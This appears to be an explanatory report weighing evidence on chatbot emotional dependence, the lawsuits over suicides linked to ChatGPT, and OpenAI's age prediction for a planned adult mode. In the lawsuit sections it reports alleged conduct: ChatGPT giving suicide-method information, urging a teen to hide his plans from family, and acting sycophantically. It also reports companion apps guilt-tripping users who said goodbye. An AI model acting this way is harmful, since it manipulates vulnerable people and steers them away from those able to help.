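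In the companion-app conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, people expressed dependence after disclosing a problem and receiving support. Some became distressed when a reply was not what they expected. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have displaced other people in the participant's life, or the participant may have been lonely to begin with.

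There is only weak evidence that memory strengthens the bond by making the chatbot seem to know the user. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations and found mostly no effect. Participants noticed the memory, but warm models also seemed more personalised to people without it.

Sexual intimacy would add a strong reward. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on written accounts by people who described themselves as hooked on chatbots. Those hooked on sexual conversations valued getting exactly the content they wanted, from a very wide range. Some explored desires they feared others would find unacceptable.

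Attachment could harm users by reducing the time they spend with other people. It could also lead a user in crisis to confide in the chatbot instead of someone able to help, and the chatbot might agree where a friend would have objected. Such crises, the subject of the "sexy suicide coach" remark, are too rare for researchers to learn much about them from experiments on a few thousand volunteers.

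### The MIT–OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The team recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of those recruited, 981 completed the study.

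The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of ChatGPT that used only text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each participant a daily task. Some got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical prompts, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

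In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from these assigned conditions. The engaging voice did not make people detectably more dependent than text did, and neither did personal conversation. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large average effect over one month, but it could easily have missed a small one.

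OpenAI's companion paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the analysis controlled for how long they used ChatGPT. That adjustment is questionable because a more engaging voice might lead people to talk for longer, and controlling for time would hide any harm from the extra time.

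Participants could choose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes. Those who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, whichever experimental condition they were in. By the end, the heaviest-using tenth socialised less and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

Heavy use may have caused these changes. But people who were becoming lonelier may also have turned to ChatGPT more, or an event such as a breakup could have increased both loneliness and use. These other explanations are plausible because participants' well-being at the start strongly predicted their well-being at the end. The most common condition among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with no set task, which suggests that design matters. But there were fewer than a hundred of these users, so this is only weak evidence.

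Two features of the design limit what the trial can show about dependence. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less, but either change might have happened anyway. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, so any attachment formed before then would have counted as part of a person's starting level.

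### How people use ChatGPT outside a trial

Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT, mainly in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with it in real time. They used a language model to check more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names, without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on a particular day.

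Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most showed any given sign of emotional use rarely or never. The top tenth of users accounted for most of the emotional use, and a few people showed a particular sign in more than half of their conversations. Over time, rates stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group.

The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey. A minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face. Power users were slightly more likely to say so. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so they may not represent voice users, let alone all ChatGPT users.

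Because of this concentration, adult mode could harm a small group of users even if it left the typical user unaffected, and an average would hide that harm. People who turned it on would have chosen it to have intimate conversations, so the share at risk could be much higher among them than among all ChatGPT users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, thirteen days after Altman promised erotica. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

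OpenAI did not give a user total in that post, but Phang and colleagues put it at more than 400 million a week in early 2025. At 400 million, 0.15 percent is 600,000 people a week showing signs of heightened attachment. Each additional 100 million users would add 150,000 if the rate stayed the same.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote guides defining the signs of each problem and had outside clinicians review the definitions. The guide for emotional reliance separates healthy use from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment that interferes with relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI then used a detection system to look for these signs in real conversations.

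Rare problems are hard to count this way, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users have a concerning attachment, and that a system detects 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The system would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because some users hide their distress or never mention their attachment.

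The three percentages also overlap, since one person can show several kinds of sign, so adding them would count some people more than once. They cover a single week, and more people would show signs over a year. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any group of several hundred million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic.

The same post contains OpenAI's best support for Altman's claim that it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, 97 percent of the new model's replies met the guidelines according to automated graders, up from 50 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that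 it gave 42 percent fewer undesired answers in such conversations.

These are large improvements in what ChatGPT writes, but OpenAI did not show that they made users less attached. The model was also supposed to refuse explicit erotica at the time. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to human relationships, not replace them. In adult mode, it would have had to keep giving such answers while playing a user's lover, and OpenAI reported no test of whether it could.

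### An experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues, working mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, provide the strongest evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment. They added a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that makes replies warmer, to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. A multiplier set the vector's strength. At +1 the model was very warm, told jokes, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship. At 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

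The main trial involved 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population on census measures. Each talked with one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional subjects or UK politics, and randomly decided whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

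The table compares people who had warm models with people who had cold ones. The first five results are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Reliance on the model | 2.7 points higher |
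| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health | No detectable difference |

The changes over time are more worrying than the averages. People rated warm models about 11 points more engaging than cold ones at the first session, but about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with warm models. Kirk and colleagues compare this with some addictions, where people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

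This pattern appeared in 23 percent of individual participants. About one additional person developed it for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. When warm models were combined with emotional conversations, it was one additional person for every 11. At that rate, a company with millions of users could affect a great many people.

But the pattern is much milder than clinical dependence. A person fits it if their sadness at parting rose over four weeks while their enjoyment fell, even if both changes were small. Much of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. People who discussed emotional subjects had emotional health only 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics, and no worse than people who had just one conversation.

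Attachment rose with warmth only up to a setting of about +0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, which is fairly close to the peak. An openly amorous chatbot might put off a cross-section of British adults, but users of adult mode would have asked for one and may react differently.

### Benefits and harms of companion chatbots

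Experiments have also found benefits, mostly brief. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, particularly when the subject was negative. The study did not establish whether the improvement lasts. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, ease distress and improve mood. It also cites evidence that dependence on them can resemble an unhealthy attachment to a person.

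A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against treating companion chatbots as inherently addictive, although the participants were paid volunteers who had not sought a companion.

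Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. Those larger effects could have been helpful or harmful, because the researchers measured the size of an effect by how far a person's rating was from neutral in either direction.

The evidence from people who choose companion apps themselves is less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people, as would be expected if dependence displaces human contact.

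The study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out that people turned to chatbots because their social lives were already shrinking. Almost two thirds of the original group did not return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover missing answers. About a quarter of those who did return had stopped using chatbots altogether, so evidently many people can give them up.

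These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the benefits appear just after a conversation, while the signs of harm appear over months and among people who seek out companionship. One trial by Kirk and colleagues showed part of this pattern. Warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but the improvement faded over the month and did not lead to better mental health.

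Companies' design choices may also affect the results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out, which kept people engaged for longer. OpenAI said ChatGPT would encourage real-world relationships, so a well-designed adult mode might have caused less dependence than these apps.

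### What researchers know about erotic conversations

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0 percent of the chat sessions donated by companion app users, and requests for emotional or social support in 80.3 percent, so at least 48 percent of sessions contained both. Not all of the romance was explicit, but the overlap supports one of the assumptions behind the council's warning, that people would bring their troubles into erotic conversations.

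Interviews suggest that the effects of AI relationships depend heavily on the user. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports positive, neutral and negative experiences among 30 people interviewed about their romantic relationships with AI. The researchers concluded that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a person already has. If so, an erotic chatbot could be harmless or pleasant for most adults and dangerous for someone in despair. The study can't show how common either outcome is, because it covers only 30 people who agreed to discuss their relationships.

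Replika unintentionally created the closest thing to an experiment on erotic content when it abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the change, and did the same for ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, for the Harvard Gazette, that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent among Replika users and from 20 to 33 percent among ChatGPT users. About 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed a loss of attachment also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

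An earlier paper on Replika alone, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that users mourned the companion they felt they had lost and saw the altered one as a different being. Both papers show that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot with which they have had erotic conversations, but not that the erotic conversations caused the attachment. Replika's users had chosen an app built for intimacy, and they lost the feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. Either difference could explain why Replika's users reacted more strongly. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are also likely to be unusually heavy users.

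De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and is not a problem in itself. He thinks the danger is that users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next. That would have applied to adult mode, which OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn at any time.

| Study | What researchers compared or examined | Did they test erotic content? |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Versions of ChatGPT and daily tasks | No |
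| Phang and colleagues | Heavy and randomly chosen voice users | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold versions of one model | No |
| *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* | Chatbot conversations and journaling | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Not separately |
| *Living with AI Companions* | The same Character.AI users a year apart | Not separately |
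| *The Rise of AI Companions* | The content of donated chats | Only how common intimate roleplay was |
| *The AI Amplifier Effect* | Interviews about romantic relationships | Romance, without a comparison group |
| *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* | Users' accounts of addiction | Described, without a comparison group |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Replika users before and after an update | The loss of it, not its use |

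### Whether missing evidence favours waiting

When OpenAI put adult mode on hold in March 2026, it cited the absence of hard data on how intimate chats affect people, according to Newser. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* gives the stronger reason that there was no empirical evidence.

That is fair about explicit chats but would be too strong about attachment to chatbots in general. OpenAI had helped run a large trial that measured emotional dependence a year before the council met in January 2026, and Kirk and colleagues had published their own trial the month before the meeting. The council could therefore reasonably say that an intimate chatbot was likely to increase attachment. It had much less basis for predicting how many people would be harmed, or how much erotica would add to the effect of a chatbot's ordinary warmth.

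The case for waiting is that a general launch would have exposed a very large number of people before anyone had measured the effects. Adults already have plenty of other erotica, so a delay would have deprived them of little. The harm might also be hard to undo, because withdrawing the feature could distress the people most attached to it. But waiting produces evidence only if someone does the research in the meantime.

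In a limited trial, OpenAI could randomly give consenting adults either an explicit version of ChatGPT or an equally warm version that avoided explicit detail. This would separate the effect of erotica from the effect of affection. Phang and colleagues had already written that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. The researchers would need to measure dependence before the first conversation and follow people for months, including after access ended, since losing the chatbot might be the most painful part.

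Rare harms would still be hard to detect in such a trial. Suppose erotica doubled the weekly share of users with a concerning attachment from 0.15 to 0.30 percent. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 16,000 people in each group. A trial the size of the MIT–OpenAI one, split into two groups, would have, on average, fewer than one such person in the group without erotica. Researchers would probably also exclude anyone who was suicidal, which would protect those people but leave out the users the council was most worried about.

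The lack of evidence was a good reason not to launch adult mode for everyone, but not to rule out studying it. OpenAI could start without releasing anything, by funding long-term research on adults who already use erotic companion apps. If the results were not alarming, it could run a small trial of its own, then release the feature gradually, with enough monitoring to detect harms that a small trial would miss.

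## What the deaths and lawsuits show

The council's gravest warning was about suicide, with one member speaking in January 2026 of a "sexy suicide coach". Researchers can learn little about suicidal crises from experiments on volunteers, so the evidence on this warning comes from individual deaths. By the end of that month, lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for at least six suicides and a murder-suicide. The best-known complaints quote conversations in which ChatGPT acted as a close friend, therapist or parent to someone in despair, and sexual conversation is not their main focus.

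### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

The fullest account of their case is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for subjects such as geometry, chemistry and history. Late that autumn he started to write about loneliness and anxiety, and ChatGPT answered with sympathy and questions that invited him to say more. The family alleges that by early 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods, and that it later offered to draft a suicide note.

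Two of the quoted exchanges are especially relevant to emotional dependence. In one, Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything. In the other, Adam wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to the people best placed to help.

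The family also blames changes to OpenAI's rules for its models. The company originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, it told the model to let users who brought up self-harm feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, when OpenAI loosened its general approach to difficult subjects, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, according to the complaint.

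Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint for journalists. The share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent over the same period. The lawyers attribute the rise to the February change. But Adam may also have turned to ChatGPT more as his condition worsened, and the timing fits both explanations. The change in OpenAI's rules also doesn't prove that ChatGPT began to behave differently that day.

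Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI expressed sympathy and, on the day of the filing, published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The Raines' lawyers point out that the company acknowledged the same day that its safeguards can "degrade" over a long exchange. This matters for adult mode because a continuing erotic relationship with a chatbot would consist largely of long exchanges.

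In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025), OpenAI responded that the original complaint had used selected parts of Adam's chats, which needed more context. It did not deny in the post that ChatGPT had written the quoted replies. Its response to the court included "difficult facts" about his mental health and life circumstances, and it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to read more of the quotations in context.

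### The Austin Gordon case

Austin Gordon died by suicide in 2025, aged 40, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. In *Tell Everyone*, Cole (2026) tells Gordon's story for 404 Media, drawing on the 59-page complaint and an interview with his former partner, Megan Jones.

Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories, private jokes and trivia. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it answered, "I appreciate you too." When he said the same thing in 2025, after OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o, it answered, "I love you too." He called it Juniper and it called him Seeker. It referred to itself several times as his "digital father".

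The two answers suggest that ChatGPT had become more willing to play a loving companion. The new model may be only part of the reason, because by 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on what it had stored about Gordon. Gray alleges in the complaint that this memory deepened the intimacy, along with the chatbot's humanlike manner and "excessive sycophancy".

After Gordon ended his relationship with Jones for the last time, he told ChatGPT that he still loved her and wanted her back. It replied that this was a bad idea for now and that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. The advice was sensible enough, but the promise is more troubling because a worried friend might have called someone.

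In February 2026, OpenAI responded to the growing number of lawsuits by asking the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out many relevant circumstances. The request is reasonable, since plaintiffs use a complaint to argue their own side and choose which conversations to quote.

### Where the litigation stands

In November 2025, seven more lawsuits followed the Raines', four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. If this is true, the council's members were not the first to warn OpenAI about emotional manipulation before a release.

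On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases in California's state courts, including Raine and Gray. In coordinated cases, one judge manages the shared evidence and legal arguments, but each family keeps its own claim and may have its own trial. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Murphy also paused all the cases until a new judge took charge.

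The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The lawsuits depend largely on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by proving that a defect caused harm, without proving that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this standard would not apply. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects in a product.

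The coordinated cases appear to have had no verdict or settlement by early December 2026, and no trial date is publicly known. The families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and their estates are suing OpenAI separately. Judge Seeborg let the son's case continue in federal court alongside the state proceedings, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that deciding whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death would not necessarily settle whether it caused the son's. A court may therefore need separate proof of what caused each death, even when both involve the same chat logs.

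State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The complaints also treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. The same lawyers represent all eight states and much of the text is identical, so the complaints are not eight independent findings.

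### Adult mode and the council in the lawsuits

The Raines' lawyers made the clearest known link between these cases and adult mode. In their *News Alert*, written about a week after Altman promised erotica, they argued that erotic chatbots would deepen "the emotional bonds that make ChatGPT so dangerous". The plan was announced in October and could not have contributed to a death in April, but the lawyers used it to argue that OpenAI was still weakening its protections. The council made a very similar objection three months later.

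No known lawsuit cites the council's opposition. It would do little to help plaintiffs in most of the cases, because a warning from January 2026 isn't evidence of what OpenAI knew when Adam Raine or Austin Gordon died. It could be more useful in cases about later deaths, although the warning concerned a feature that OpenAI never released. The lawsuits may still reveal more about the council, because plaintiffs can demand relevant internal documents, and a court might decide that these include any record of the January meeting.

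### What case reports can establish

These cases are unusually informative because chat logs preserve conversations that the person may have hidden from everyone. After most suicides, investigators depend heavily on what relatives noticed and remember. With a log, they can also prove that a safeguard failed and see what the user and the chatbot wrote before it did.

Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025 at age 29. Her case is a useful comparison because her parents decided not to sue. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Rhitu Chatterjee, 2026) reports that her mother gave NPR a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, while her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

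Altman had promised that ChatGPT would respond appropriately to adults in crisis, and OpenAI says an appropriate response includes referral to a crisis line. Rottenberg's case shows that a referral may not be enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a human trained to assess the risk and arrange care.

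Rottenberg's mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The log can't show whether this is true, because Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts anyway. Every case has this problem, since nobody can observe what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

The family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, has a stronger argument that existing illness did not cause his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, states that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. Those facts rule out some explanations, but an illness can go unnoticed, as Rottenberg's largely did. Habib died about six months after OpenAI reported large improvements in how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations. If the complaint is accurate, those improvements did not prevent a serious failure.

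The 33 lawsuits also don't show how common such failures are, because many families never see the chats or choose not to sue, and people whom ChatGPT helped have no reason to go to court. The Raines' lawyers cite an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, and call it an admission. But about 14,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week. If a tenth of them used ChatGPT, as roughly a tenth of the world's population does, some 1,400 users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

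Some of the apparent corroboration is repetition. Florida's account of Adam Raine's death, for example, cites his parents' complaint. The lawyers who asked for coordination used identical words to attribute five quite different deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". They also gave two different ages for one of the men. Such documents are good evidence of what families allege, but they are not clinical histories.

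### Sexual and romantic conversations

Affection, but not explicit sex, is a recurring theme in the cases against OpenAI. Gordon and ChatGPT said they loved each other, though the chatbot compared itself to a father. The Raines describe ChatGPT as a friend and confidant. Habib's family says his conversations were about Stoic philosophy and the idea that life is suffering.

The Florida attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT replaces human relationships as "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner". But its main example of how the chatbot draws people in is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery.

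The lack of erotic conversations in these cases doesn't show that such conversations are safe. OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse explicit erotica throughout this period, so few cases involving it could have arisen.

The closest case concerns another company, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had romantic and sexual conversations with it. Character.AI and co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

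Setzer's case shows that sexual conversation, strong attachment and suicide can occur together, but it doesn't show that the sexual content made his death more likely. He was also a child using an app built around role-play, whereas OpenAI planned adult mode for adults.

The deaths therefore only partly support the adviser's fear. They are strong evidence that ChatGPT has responded dangerously to suicidal people who trusted it, but weak evidence that erotica would make this worse. Habib's case suggests that a conversation can go badly wrong without any romance. The eight cases in the original request for coordination also all concern GPT-4o, whereas adult mode would probably have used a newer model with better safeguards.

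Still, there are good reasons to expect erotica to add to the risk. People may be more reluctant to show relatives a conversation that contains sex, and secrecy was already a problem for Raine and Rottenberg. After weeks of intimate exchanges, it could also be harder for ChatGPT to break off an erotic role-play in time to help someone in crisis. An age limit would not have removed this danger, because Gordon and Rottenberg were adults, as were three of the five people whose deaths were part of the coordination request.

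## Could minors have been kept out?

The council also warned that minors would get into adult mode. OpenAI could not have kept out every teenager, but it could probably have kept out far more of them by requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica. Age prediction was a weaker barrier, and its latest publicly known error rate for minors is the 12 percent reported by the Journal.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

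OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses.

Most of these signals are weak by themselves. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher. The software has to combine many signals, and a new account provides few.

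OpenAI automatically gives extra protections to anyone who says they are under 18. Age prediction therefore matters mostly for teenagers who claim to be adults, and for adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers.

OpenAI said in January that it would "default to a safer experience" when it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. It had made the same promise in October 2025, when it told reporters that adults would have ways to prove their age and unlock adult features, according to Fortune (2025). If its age-prediction software later reclassifies an adult account as a minor's, OpenAI adds the teen protections and invites the user to verify their age.

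### How an adult can prove their age

Persona, an outside company, handles age verification. As OpenAI described the process in November 2026, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it asks for a document, it checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account.

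Because of that last step, OpenAI would no longer check a parent's verified account for signs of a child, even if a teenager borrowed it. A selfie alone is also imperfect because a 17-year-old can look just like an 18-year-old. Matching a face to a document is harder to get around, but it requires users to hand over more personal information.

Adults whom OpenAI wrongly classes as minors can keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions instead of verifying their age. After the January launch, some of them worried that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. In September 2025, OpenAI had called the policy "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

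It is unclear whether adult mode would have required this kind of proof from everyone. Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults" suggests it would, but The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. If everyone had needed to provide proof, a minor whom the age-prediction software mistook for an adult would still have had to get past Persona.

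### The 12 percent and 10 percent figures

The Journal's figure is the share of minors that age prediction wrongly classed as adults. Tangermann attributes it to sources inside OpenAI. Engadget writes that the rate was about 12 percent "at one point", and The Decoder writes that it was 12 percent "at times", so the rate may have been different when the Journal published its article in March 2026.

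The Financial Times reported an error rate of more than 10 percent. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* described this as the rate for techniques that OpenAI had introduced since the start of the year. It is less clear which users the figure covers. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) refers to errors in predicting "users' ages", and The Next Web took the figure to mean that OpenAI could misclassify one in ten users, including adults.

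An error rate for all users would be a poor measure of how well the software protected minors. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users were under 18, software that classed everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 10 percent of users, but it would not keep any minors out.

The two newspapers may have been reporting the same test, with one rounding the result. The rate might also have fallen slightly between two tests, or the figures might measure different things. The figures therefore don't show that the software was improving.

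The makeup of the test sample is also unknown. The software would probably do better on minors who had used ChatGPT for months than on those with new accounts, and better on 13-year-olds than on 17-year-olds. A test that included many teenagers who had given their real age would overstate how well the software caught those who lied.

In its reported reply, OpenAI said its software met industry standards but gave no error rate and named no standard. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had argued in October 2025 that the system would need rigorous testing and audits. No published audit has established what the two figures measured.

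### What the estimate of 12 million counts

Engadget and The Decoder report that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. Twelve percent of that is 12 million, which is why several outlets warned that millions of minors could reach erotic chats.

The calculation assumes that the 12 percent rate applies to all of those minors. If half of them had given their real age, OpenAI would already have been protecting that half. If the rate applied only to the other half, the total would be 6 million. If 12 percent was the average for all minors, honest or not, the total would still be 12 million, but the software would have missed 24 percent of the half who lied.

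Each total counts minors whom OpenAI would have treated as adults, and many of them would never have had an erotic chat. To have one, a minor would have had to want it, turn the setting on (assuming it was off by default), and possibly pass an identity check. If 5 percent of the 12 million had done so, 600,000 minors would have had erotic chats. The 5 percent is an illustration, because nobody measured how many would have tried.

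Minors who tried to get in might also have been harder to detect than the average minor. A teenager who wanted erotica had a reason to open a new account with a false date of birth, avoid mentioning school or borrow an adult's phone. The 12 percent rate may not account for such efforts, which the council reportedly expected.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

OpenAI could have missed fewer minors without improving the software. Such software typically scores how likely each account is to belong to a minor, and the company chooses the score above which teen protections apply. Lowering that threshold catches more minors but also applies the protections to more adults.

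The table is illustrative and assumes 100 million minors and 900 million adults, a total close to the more than 1 billion weekly users OpenAI claimed in September 2026. All the error rates except the 12 percent are invented.

| Threshold | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 percent (12 million) | 3 percent (27 million) |
| Strict | 6 percent (6 million) | 10 percent (90 million) |
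| Very strict | 2 percent (2 million) | 25 percent (225 million) |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one would stop 6 million more minors but misclassify 63 million more adults, or about ten adults for each minor. Moving from strict to very strict would misclassify about 34 more adults for each additional minor stopped. At the very strict threshold, about 70 percent of the accounts with teen protections would belong to adults.

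Each of those adults would have to choose between a restricted ChatGPT and an identity check. Some have good reasons to avoid the check, such as not owning an accepted document or not trusting an outside company with a photo of their face. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but it might need to analyse more of what people do and write, which would mean less privacy even for users whom OpenAI never asks for a document.

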